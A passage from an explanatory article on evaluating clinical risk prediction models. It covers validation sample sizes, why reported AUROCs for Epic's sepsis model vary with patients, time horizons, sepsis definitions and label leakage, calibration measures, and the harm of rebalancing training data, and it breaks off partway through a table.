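Once a study at one site has a few hundred events, adding more hardly reduces the uncertainty about the AUROC at other sites. Statistics Views' *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, a summary for general readers, stresses the need to validate a model where it will be used. That is good advice if the hospital has enough events. A local test with 20 events has a margin of ±0.11, which is no better than relying on a very large study from elsewhere, but a test with 100 events has less than half that margin. The value of τ comes from cardiovascular models,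 though, and the AUROC of models for sepsis or suicide may vary more or less between hospitals.

### How many events a validation study needs

Researchers planning a validation can use the standard error formula in reverse, starting from the margin they want. For an expected AUROC of 0.85:

| 95% margin | Events needed | Patients at a 1% event rate | Patients at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 90 | 9,000 | 90,000 |
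| ±0.025 | 360 | 36,000 | 360,000 |
| ±0.01 | 2,250 | 225,000 | 2,250,000 |

A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 events, which at this AUROC gives a margin of about ±0.05. That many events may be enough to show that a model is much better than chance, but it is too few to choose between models with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.86.

Richard Riley and colleagues, whose guidance on sample size is widely used, advise against relying on a fixed number of events. They recommend deciding how precise the estimates of AUROC, calibration and net benefit must be, calculating the sample size each one needs, and using the largest. Calibration often needs the most patients, so a study planned around the AUROC alone may be too small.

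Riley and colleagues also have a method, meant to limit overfitting, for calculating the minimum sample size for developing a model. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) applies it to simulated datasets, the smallest of which has 200 patients and about six events. Meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee that a later validation will have enough events. Suicide followed only about 0.05% of the veterans' hospital discharges described earlier, so even the 90 events needed for a margin of ±0.05 would take about 180,000 discharges.

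## How the choice of patients, time window and outcome changes the AUROC

A model's AUROC depends on which patients are included, which of the model's scores are counted and what counts as an event. A larger study gives a more precise AUROC, but researchers still have to make these choices. Researchers at the University of Michigan got AUROCs of 0.87, 0.62 and 0.47 for one sepsis model, in the same set of hospitalisations, by counting different scores. A hospital should check that the model, patients and way of counting behind a reported AUROC match its own plans.

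Epic's sepsis model is a good case to study because hundreds of US hospitals use it and researchers have evaluated it in many ways.

### Version 1 and the 2021 Michigan study

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 and reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers at Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, about 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. Their hospital sent an alert when the score reached 6, which happened in 18% of hospitalisations. At that threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

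In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh gives two reasons for the gap. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model developed that way predicts the sepsis that clinicians notice, at the time they notice it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the ones Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

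Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said their threshold was low and would suit "a rapid response team that wants to cast a wide net". The threshold criticism is fair for the PPV and the number of alerts, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and no threshold changes the AUROC. Tuning could raise the AUROC only by refitting the model, and Dutta and colleagues describe version 1's coefficients as static.

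Version 1's AUROC also varies, and 0.63 is only one estimate of it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65, with individual results from 0.54 to 0.72. When Wong and colleagues ran version 1 silently alongside version 2 at four health systems, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

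### Patients who are easy to rank

Nine of the 11 results that Patel and colleagues pooled come from one study of networked hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The two hospitals with sepsis rates of about 12% had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56, while the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%, both had 0.72. The pattern is less consistent among the hospitals in between.

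A higher event rate doesn't lower the AUROC by itself. But a hospital where sepsis is common usually has sicker patients overall, and patients with sepsis are harder to identify when the others also have a fast pulse and abnormal blood tests.

The same thing happens within a hospital system. Dutta and colleagues evaluated version 2, which Epic released in 2022 and which hospitals can train on their own records. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the one Epic used to develop it, the results were:

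| Patients | Encounters | With sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in the emergency department, not admitted | 135,163 | 0.3% | 0.92 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 43,247 | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| Admitted directly | 8,983 | 10.2% | 0.80 |
| Admitted after an operation | 9,704 | 2.2% | 0.84 |
| All encounters | 198,494 | 2.9% | 0.89 |

(The last row also includes 1,397 obstetric admissions, with one case of sepsis.)

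The overall AUROC of 0.89 is well above the 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, even though these patients accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases. The AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient with sepsis and one without, that the model orders correctly. Patients who were not admitted from the emergency department made up 70% of those without sepsis, so about 52% of all pairs (0.74 × 0.70) compare an admitted patient with sepsis to a patient without sepsis who was not admitted. Many of these pairs are easy to order, such as a patient with pneumonia and one with a sprained ankle, and this raises the overall AUROC.

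The AUROC of 0.75 applies only to pairs in which both patients were admitted from the emergency department, which make up 15% of all pairs. The other 85% must have averaged about 0.91 for the overall AUROC to be 0.89.

The AUROC also fell as severity at triage rose. It was 0.95 among patients whom triage nurses rated "less urgent" (only 30 of them had sepsis), 0.86 among the "emergent" and 0.74 among those needing immediate attention. Age can have a similar effect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. The model's AUROC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 among patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases.

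The AUROC of 0.89 is appropriate if a hospital wants to score everyone who walks into the emergency department, because patients with sprained ankles then belong in the test. If the hospital wants alerts for patients already in a bed, the overall figure overstates how well the model ranks those patients by risk.

### A higher AUROC with a lower PPV

Easy patients raise the AUROC, but they also make the event rarer, which lowers the PPV. Two of the four health systems studied by Wong and colleagues illustrate this. Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) is a large academic centre that takes complicated cases. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, is a safety-net hospital where half of the patients without sepsis left within about five hours. The researchers set each site's threshold to detect 60% of sepsis cases.

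| | OHSU | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 12% | 4% |
| Sepsis rate among patients analysed | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 26% | 20% |

The model had a higher AUROC at MetroHealth than at OHSU, but it also produced more false alerts there for each true one. An alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 15 at MetroHealth and 5 at OHSU, but sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. Staff there would therefore have to check five flagged patients to find one case, compared with four at OHSU.

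Wong and colleagues suggest that another reason the model ranked patients better at MetroHealth is that about 60% of sepsis there began in the emergency department, compared with 44% at OHSU. Sepsis that patients already have when they arrive is easier to predict than sepsis that develops on the ward.

### One result per patient, or one per score

The figures so far count each hospital encounter once, but with a new score every 15 minutes, a patient who stays four days gets about 384 scores. In an encounter-level evaluation, researchers reduce these to one result, usually the highest score before sepsis began or the patient left. In a prediction-level evaluation, they keep every score and check whether sepsis began within a set time afterwards, called the time horizon.

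Wong and colleagues did both, keeping the same thresholds:

| What they counted | OHSU AUROC | OHSU PPV | MetroHealth AUROC | MetroHealth PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each encounter | 0.85 | 26% | 0.92 | 20% |
| Each score, sepsis within 4 hours | 0.82 | 2% | 0.86 | 2% |
| Each score, sepsis within 12 hours | 0.81 | 4% | 0.85 | 5% |
| Each score, sepsis at any time in the stay | 0.79 | 26% | 0.83 | 24% |

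Across all four health systems, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 per encounter, but the PPV per score was only 2% to 4% with a four-hour horizon. Staff who responded to every high score would have to do so 24 to 69 times to find one patient about to develop sepsis.

The PPV falls because events are much rarer per score than per admission. In the invented hospital group, 1% of admissions include a deterioration. If every patient stays four days and gets 384 scores, only 16 of a deteriorating patient's scores count as events with a four-hour horizon. The event rate per score is therefore 1% × 16/384, or about 0.04%. If the model's likelihood ratio stayed at 8, the PPV would be about 0.3% instead of 7.5%.

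Lengthening the horizon raises the PPV, because more scores are followed by an event within it. It also lowers the AUROC, because many of the scores newly counted as positive come from a time when the patient still looked well, and these are harder to rank above the negatives. A hospital comparing two published evaluations could easily mistake a difference in horizon for a difference between models.

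In a study of version 1 of the Epic sepsis model, the PPV of the same alerts depended on the time window. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 encounters at two county emergency departments in Houston, 7,183 of which had an alert. The PPV was 7.6% when only sepsis within six hours of the alert counted, and 31.4% when sepsis at any point in the encounter counted. About half of the patients counted as successes in the higher figure already had sepsis when the alert fired, so only about 16% of all the alerts came before a case of sepsis.

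### How taking the highest score distorts the AUROC

Tuttle and colleagues found a much larger gap between per-patient and per-prediction evaluation. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. Its PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, so the number of false alerts for each true one rose from about 6 to 24.

They calculated their per-patient figure using a common procedure. They took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for each patient who developed it, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else.

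No ward could apply this procedure in real time, because nobody knows when a patient's last eight hours before sepsis have started. The procedure also hides some false alerts. If a patient had a high score on Monday and developed sepsis on Thursday, the Monday score is excluded from the calculation, although someone would have had to respond to it.

There is a further problem in that the two groups have different numbers of scores, and a patient with more scores has more chances of a high one. Suppose a useless model gives everyone random numbers. If a patient with sepsis has *a* scores and a patient without it has *b*, the highest of all *a* + *b* numbers is equally likely to be any of them, so:

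chance that the patient with sepsis has the higher maximum = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A score every 15 minutes for eight hours gives 32 scores. In the Boston data, the median stay without sepsis was 4.7 hours, or about 19 scores. The random model has no skill, but it would rank a pair of patients with these numbers of scores correctly 32 times out of 51, which is an AUROC of 0.63.

Tuttle and colleagues conclude that short stays among patients without sepsis inflate the AUROC. The formula shows that the bias can also run the other way. A quarter of their patients without sepsis stayed for more than 30 hours and had over 120 scores, and against those patients the random model would be right only about 21% of the time. (Real scores taken 15 minutes apart are much alike, so the true effect is weaker in both directions.)

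*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) documents this opposite bias. The researchers applied a neural network trained on US intensive care records to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. Patients without sepsis tended to have more scores than patients with sepsis had before its onset. The researchers then cut off the record of each patient without sepsis at a time since admission taken from a patient who developed it. This evened out the number of scores, and the AUROC based on the highest score rose by 0.08.

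The same study covers another common method that uses a single score from a fixed time before sepsis, such as six hours. Patients without sepsis have no onset to count back from, so researchers often count back from discharge instead. That makes the task too easy, since a patient six hours from going home is usually well. On the US test data, matching the times lowered the AUROC from this method by 0.14.

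Other evaluations of version 2 of Epic's model found much smaller drops than the one from 0.86 to 0.62, so 0.62 isn't necessarily the model's real AUROC. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC fell from 0.89 per encounter to 0.84 per score with an eight-hour horizon, and Wong and colleagues found drops of 0.03 to 0.07 with a four-hour horizon.

Part of the difference may arise because Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version of the model, which nobody had retrained on local records. They also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission, starting at two hours, and averaged them. So they compared a patient still in hospital at hour ten only with others still there at that hour, when most of the patients who were easy to classify had gone home. This is a harder test than ranking scores from all hours together, and a reasonable one for a ward, but it doesn't show how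 well the model ranks patients on arrival. Tuttle and colleagues say that neither kind of evaluation is fully satisfactory.

### Three definitions of sepsis

Researchers have no blood test that settles who has sepsis, so they identify cases from the record with a set of rules. Dutta and colleagues compared three:

- **Sepsis-3** requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Researchers use it most often, and Epic trained version 2 on it.
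- **SEP-1** requires organ dysfunction and at least two signs of body-wide inflammation, such as fever or a fast pulse. US hospitals report their quality of care against it.
- **Adult Sepsis Event** requires a culture, a sustained course of antibiotics and organ dysfunction. Public health agencies designed it for counting cases.

The scores were identical in each comparison, but the AUROC was not:

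| Patients | SEP-1 | Sepsis-3 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Admitted directly | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

So one could honestly report an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.67 for this model, depending on the patients and the definition of sepsis. The highest figures are for SEP-1, which is odd because the model was trained on Sepsis-3. One plausible reason is that the signs of inflammation in SEP-1 come largely from vital signs and blood counts, the kind of data the model also uses.

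The definitions rank differently on other measures. The AUPRC was highest for Sepsis-3 (0.24, compared with 0.16 for SEP-1 and 0.11 for Adult Sepsis Event), partly because more patients met that definition. The median warning time before sepsis also varied. At thresholds that balanced sensitivity and specificity, it was 4.5 hours under SEP-1, 3.4 hours under Sepsis-3 and 1.4 hours under Adult Sepsis Event.

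### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at two o'clock and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so its score rises sharply at a quarter past two. At four o'clock, the patient's organ function has worsened enough to meet the definition of sepsis. In this example of what researchers call label leakage, a standard evaluation would count the rise as a correct prediction almost two hours ahead, although the doctor already suspected sepsis.

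Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much it mattered for version 1, which did use antibiotics as an input. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a marker of poor blood supply to the tissues) before the patient met the definition. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to three different points:

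| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). In support of this, the AUROC was lowest when the researchers stopped at the orders that signal suspicion most directly. It was 0.53 when they stopped at the first blood culture, compared with 0.61 at the first order for fluids.

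The drop could be due to leakage, but also to any model having less data early in a stay. At the first of these orders, patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record, compared with 79 by the time they met the definition. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. Perhaps 0.06 of the fall in Epic's model therefore came from relying on orders, and the rest from having less data or from the way of counting.

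The way of counting probably affected these AUROCs. Patients with sepsis met the definition after a median of five hours, while the others stayed a median of 86 hours and so had far more chances of a high score. This would have lowered the 0.62 and may also help explain why the last figure, 0.47, was below 0.5. The 0.47 is therefore weak evidence that the model ranked patients backwards. The 0.87 was biased upward, because patients with sepsis stayed about three times as long as the others.

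The 2021 Michigan study addressed the question more directly by checking whether patients had already received timely antibiotics. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but only 183 of those 843 had not received timely antibiotics. Those 183 were one in 38 of the 6,971 hospitalisations with alerts, whereas the PPV of 12%, or about one in eight, counts all 843.

According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic responded to the 2024 study by saying that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. Such evidence, if sound, would matter more than any AUROC, but it would not show whether the model spots sepsis before doctors do.

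Version 2 has done better on this test. When Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at each site. Among the cases the model detected, the median alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order.

Dutta and colleagues also found little or no drop when they stopped at the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic, but stopping at the first lactate order lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75. That is a large drop, although they concluded that there was no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Removing many low-risk patients from the comparison would lower the AUROC and raise the AUPRC, so the drop may be due more to the change in patients than to leakage.

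Even these tests depend on clinicians' decisions, because Sepsis-3 requires a clinician to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. If nobody suspects a patient's sepsis, the record shows a non-event and flagging that patient counts as a false positive, even though a warning would be most useful in such cases.

The official onset time may also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centres read descriptions based on eight real cases. They would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. An alert three hours before the official onset would therefore come, on average, four hours after these clinicians would have started treatment.

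### Repeated alerts and silencing

A patient whose score stays high can set off an alert every 15 minutes, so hospitals often silence further alerts for some hours after the first. In the Berlin study, a threshold that caught 80% of sepsis produced 0.55 alerts an hour (about 13 a day) for each patient who never developed it. Silencing alerts for four hours cut this to about three a day.

Wong and colleagues also found that silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced the number of alerts, but they point out that it can't make the remaining ones more accurate. It can even block the useful ones. Suppose a patient triggers an alert at 9 a.m. and develops sepsis at 6 p.m. With an eight-hour horizon, the 9 a.m. alert counts as false, and further alerts are silenced until 5 p.m., which is seven of the eight hours when an alert would have counted as true. When Tuttle and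 colleagues added eight hours of silencing to their per-prediction evaluation, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

That result slightly understates the model's benefit. A nurse who checked the patient at nine might well have watched them more closely for the rest of the day, which the calculation doesn't count. But the result still means that a hospital should evaluate its silencing rule together with the model, especially as alerts cluster in the first hours after arrival, when many are false.

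### Matching the count to the use

The right evaluation depends on what staff will do with the score.

| Use of the score | What to count |
|---|---|
| One decision at a set moment, such as triage | The score at that moment, for everyone who faces the decision |
| Putting a patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay | One result per stay, with comparable cut-off times for patients with and without sepsis |
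| Paging someone whenever the score is high | Every alert that gets past the silencing rule, with a horizon short enough for staff to act on |
| Finding sepsis that nobody suspects | Only scores from before the first order for tests or treatment |

Wong and colleagues reported four to eight alerts per case when sepsis at any later time in the stay counts, which is the relevant figure for a watchlist, and 24 to 69 with a four-hour horizon, which is the relevant figure for a pager. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* recommends counting every score for any model that monitors patients continuously. It considers horizons beyond about 12 hours unlikely to be clinically useful, because an alert that early may not prompt any specific action.

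A hospital should also count the patients a study excluded. Epic advises against using version 2's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. At the threshold used there, the model detected 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases.

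## Calibration: whether the predicted risks are correct

Dividing every predicted risk by 100 does not change the AUROC. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. A woman's predicted risk of 90% would become 0.9%, far below the 10% threshold for more extensive surgery, but the AUROC would still be 0.91.

The same change would stop the invented deterioration model from ever raising an alert, because its threshold corresponds to a risk of about 1.6% and no patient's predicted risk could exceed 1% after the division.

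Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often events occur. It matters whenever someone treats the model's output as a probability, for example to set a threshold or to tell a patient their risk. A hospital that flags the top 10% of scores needs only the ranking to be correct.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels, each stricter than the one before.

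| Level | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the event rate |
| Weak | The average is right, and the risks are on the whole neither too extreme nor too close together |
| Moderate | Among patients with any given predicted risk, such as 8%, that share have the event |
| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every combination of the model's inputs |

Strong calibration is unachievable in practice. For example, the ward model eCARTv5 has 97 inputs, so hardly any two patients share the same combination of values, and nobody could check the predicted risk for each combination. Moderate calibration is a realistic aim, and it is what most people mean when they call a model well calibrated.

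### The observed-to-expected ratio, intercept and slope

The simplest check compares the number of events with the number the model predicted:

O:E ratio = number of events / sum of the predicted risks

ADNEX was developed with data from 5,909 women recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. The predicted risks added up to about 353, so there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted (O:E ratio 1.23, 95% interval 1.17 to 1.29).

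The other two measures use log-odds, where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Researchers fit two logistic regressions to the validation patients, with the model's predicted risk as the only input:

log-odds of the event = *a* + logit(predicted risk)

log-odds of the event = *a*′ + *b* × logit(predicted risk)

The calibration intercept is *a*, from the first equation, and the calibration slope is *b*, from the second.

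| Measure | Correct value | If lower | If higher | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O:E ratio | 1 | Risks too high | Risks too low | 1.23 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | Risks too high | Risks too low | 0.81 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | Risks too extreme | Risks too close together | 0.93 |

An intercept of 0.81 means that the odds of cancer were on average 2.25 times (*e*^0.81) what ADNEX predicted. A woman with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of about 20%.

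The slope describes how fast the real odds rise with the predicted odds. With a slope of 0.5, the real odds only double when the predicted odds quadruple. A slope this low usually comes from overfitting, when a model has learned chance patterns in its training data. ADNEX's slope had a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.05, so the spread of its predicted risks was about right. Its main problem was that the risks were too low.

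All three measures are averages, so errors can cancel out. A model could overestimate risk in the middle of its range, underestimate it at both ends, and still have an O:E ratio of 1.

### How to draw a calibration plot

A plot shows errors that cancel out in the averages. To draw one:

1. Take each validation patient's predicted risk and outcome, coded 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the outcomes. A common method, loess, estimates the event rate at each predicted risk from the patients with similar predictions, giving the closest ones the most weight.
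3. Plot the estimated event rate against the predicted risk, with a 95% confidence band and a diagonal line for perfect calibration.
4. Add the distribution of predicted risks, separately for events and non-events, to show where the patients are.

Where the curve is above the diagonal, the model underestimates risk. ADNEX's curve was above it almost everywhere.

An older method sorts patients by predicted risk into ten groups of equal size and plots one point for each group. This works badly for rare events. If the invented model's risks are correct, about 790 of its 1,000 events are in the top group, where predicted risks run from 1.7% to over 80%. A single point, at an average of 7.9%, represents that whole range. The next group has an average risk of 1.1%. The other eight groups contain 80,000 patients but only about 105 events.

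A smooth curve that covers the full range from 0% to 100% can hide errors at low predicted risks. About 96% of the invented group's patients have a predicted risk below 5%, so nearly all of them are squeezed into the bottom left corner. If patients at the threshold, with a predicted risk of 1.6%, really had a risk of 3.2%, their risk would be double what the model predicted. But the curve would be only 1.6 percentage points off the diagonal, and few readers would notice.

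A second plot can solve this problem by covering only risks from 0% to 10%, or by using logarithmic axes, on which a doubling of risk is the same distance everywhere. The part of the curve around the decision threshold matters most. The right half of the full plot deserves much less attention, because only about 200 of the 100,000 patients have a predicted risk of 50% or more. In a study a tenth of the size, that half of the curve would depend on about 20 people.

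Some papers report a Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead, which gives a p-value for the hypothesis that the grouped points lie on the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues call it outdated. The test can miss serious errors in a small study and give a statistically significant result for trivial errors in a very large one, and its p-value doesn't show whether the risks are too high or too low.

### Why one number misleads when events are rare

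Several measures summarize the calibration plot in one number. The expected calibration error is the average absolute gap between mean predicted risk and event rate across groups of patients, weighted by group size. The integrated calibration index is similar but uses a smooth curve instead of groups. ADNEX's index was 0.094, so its predicted risks differed from the event rates estimated by the curve by about nine percentage points on average.

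The Brier score measures calibration and ranking together. It is the average of (predicted risk − outcome)², so lower is better. It is useful because incorrect risks can score better than the correct ones only by chance.

All of these figures can look excellent for a useless model when events are rare. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 1% for each of the 100,000 admissions. The average is right, and 1% of the patients with a predicted risk of 1% do have the event, so the calibration error is zero. The Brier score is:

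0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099

ADNEX had a Brier score of 0.133, over 13 times as high, although it ranks tumours well and the flat prediction ranks nobody. The scores aren't comparable because nearly half the women had cancer. Predicting the event rate *p* for everyone gives a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at an event rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%. (Van Calster and colleagues print the second figure as 0.09, apparently a slip.)

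The scaled Brier score allows for this:

scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / Brier score of predicting the event rate for everyone

A perfect model scores 1 and the flat prediction scores 0. ADNEX scored 0.47. For the invented group, with the same bell curves as before:

| Predictions | AUROC | O:E ratio | Average calibration error | Brier score | Scaled Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
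| Correct risks | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0.0080 | 0.19 |
| 1% for everyone | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0 |
| Correct risks divided by 100 | 0.93 | 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | −0.01 |

The predictions in the last row have an average calibration error of less than one percentage point, about a tenth of ADNEX's, even though every predicted risk is 100 times too low. When nearly all risks are small, even a very large relative error is small in absolute terms. The Brier score has the same weakness, because errors in the predicted risks raise it by their average square, and the square of one percentage point is 0.0001.

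Scaling helps, but a model with correct risks and an AUROC of 0.93 has a scaled score of only 0.19, which looks poor to anyone expecting a figure near 1. The scaled score is useful for comparing models on the same patients. The O:E ratio and a plot magnified around the threshold are more informative for judging one model's risks.

### How balancing the training data distorts risks

Many developers regard a low event rate as a defect in the training data and correct it, usually until half the patients have the event. There are four common ways to do this:

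- Random undersampling discards most of the non-events.
- Random oversampling duplicates the events.
- SMOTE creates artificial events by blending the data of similar real ones.
- Class weights make each event count for more during training.

In the odds formula used earlier for PPV, discarding non-events at random leaves the likelihood ratio alone but changes the starting odds from 1:99 to 1:1. A model trained on the balanced data therefore learns odds that are 99 times too high. The correction is the same as for a PPV from a case-control study:

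real odds = predicted odds × (odds of an event in practice / odds of an event in the training data)

With an event rate of 1% in practice and 50% in training, this means dividing the predicted odds by 99.

| Risk predicted after balancing | Real risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50% |

If the invented model had been trained on balanced data, its AUROC would still be 0.93, but its predicted risks would add up to about 21,200 events instead of 1,000. About 15,200 patients would have a predicted risk of at least 50%, and only 5.6% of them would deteriorate. The scaled Brier score would be −9.4.

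Class weights cause the same distortion, because giving each event a weight of 99 is much like including 99 copies of it in the training data. In a worked example, Probabl's *Miscalibration caused by data points reweighting* describes a logistic regression with balanced weights as "completely miscalibrated".

### Simulations and ten clinical datasets

In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated 24 situations with event rates of 1%, 10% or 30%. They trained logistic regressions on the original data and on data balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, then tested them on 100,000 new patients. No balancing method gave a higher median AUROC than the original data. Undersampling often lowered it, which is unsurprising because it shrinks a training set of 2,500 patients with 25 events to 50 patients.

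*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three methods on ten real datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes such as diabetes, coronary artery disease and death in intensive care. It retrained each model, changing only the balance of the training data, and tested it on data with the original event rate. The typical AUROC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. The typical Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

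If the odds formula is right, balancing should produce a calibration intercept of about −ln(non-events / events). For logistic regression, the published results are very close to this:

| Source | Event rate | Intercept expected | Intercept reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| van den Goorbergh and colleagues, simulation | 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| van den Goorbergh and colleagues, simulation | 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
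| van den Goorbergh and colleagues, simulation | 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |
| Andersen and colleagues, coronary artery disease | 11.1% | −2.1 | −2.05 to −2.12 |

In the coronary data, oversampling left the AUROC at 0.76 but worsened the Brier score from 0.089 to 0.201. The oversampled model's predicted risks were therefore much worse than predicting 11.1% for everyone, which would have scored 0.099.

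Balancing had the opposite effect in one dataset of patients with sepsis, where the outcome was survival, which occurred in 92.6% of cases. It pulled the predictions down towards 50%, so the model greatly underestimated the chance of survival, with a calibration intercept of about +2.5.

More flexible models follow the formula less closely. For death within 48 hours in intensive care, a model made of many small decision trees had an intercept of −3.16 after undersampling, close to the expected −3.0, but only −0.91 after oversampling. Perhaps such a model can fit the duplicated patients closely without raising the predicted risk for everyone else as much.

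Two of the ten datasets provide only weak evidence about the effect of balancing, because the models trained on the original data were already badly calibrated. The model for cardiovascular death had a calibration intercept of −3.30 before any balancing, which is about what balancing would produce at its event rate of roughly 3%. Its original training procedure may have included a similar adjustment.

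*The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations of six types of model at event rates of 50%, 20% and 2%. Models trained on balanced data almost always overestimated risk, and on average none was better calibrated than the models trained without correction. The main exception was a random forest with oversampling, which stayed well calibrated in the simulations but overestimated risk like the others on real intensive care records.

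Training without balancing the data didn't guarantee accurate predicted risks either. At an event rate of 2%, the calibration curves of the uncorrected models varied a great deal from one simulated dataset to the next. The training sets for those results had about 1,800 patients and so only about 36 events. The curves varied because there were too few events, a problem that balancing doesn't solve.

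### The case for rebalancing

One argument is that ordinary training neglects rare events. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* puts it this way: logistic regression aims to minimise classification errors, which biases it towards the common outcome, so it predicts too few rare events. (The same paper warns that balancing can damage calibration.)

Logistic regression chooses the coefficients that make the observed outcomes most probable, not those that minimise classification errors. In its standard form, this forces the average predicted risk in the training data to equal the event rate exactly. When the event is rare, it is correct for few patients to have a predicted risk above 50%, and the way to flag more patients is to lower the threshold.

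Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tried both remedies on data from 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, of which 20% were malignant. At a threshold of 50%, the model trained on the original data detected only 31% of the cancers, with a specificity of 96%. Balancing the data or lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the event rate in the training data, raised sensitivity to around 70% and reduced specificity to between 74% and 78%. Only balancing the data inflated the predicted risks.

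A better argument is that logistic regression is too simple a test. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on intensive care records, sentences about drug side effects, and X-rays, using models as complex as large neural networks. They also object that van den Goorbergh and colleagues relied on a fixed threshold of 50%, although that study also tested a lower threshold for the uncorrected models. Chen and colleagues chose each model's threshold to maximise F1 on separate data.

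They agree that balancing doesn't help logistic regression, and they advise against undersampling and SMOTE for any model. But oversampling and class weights raised F1 for some of the more powerful ones:

| Model and method | F1 | AUROC |
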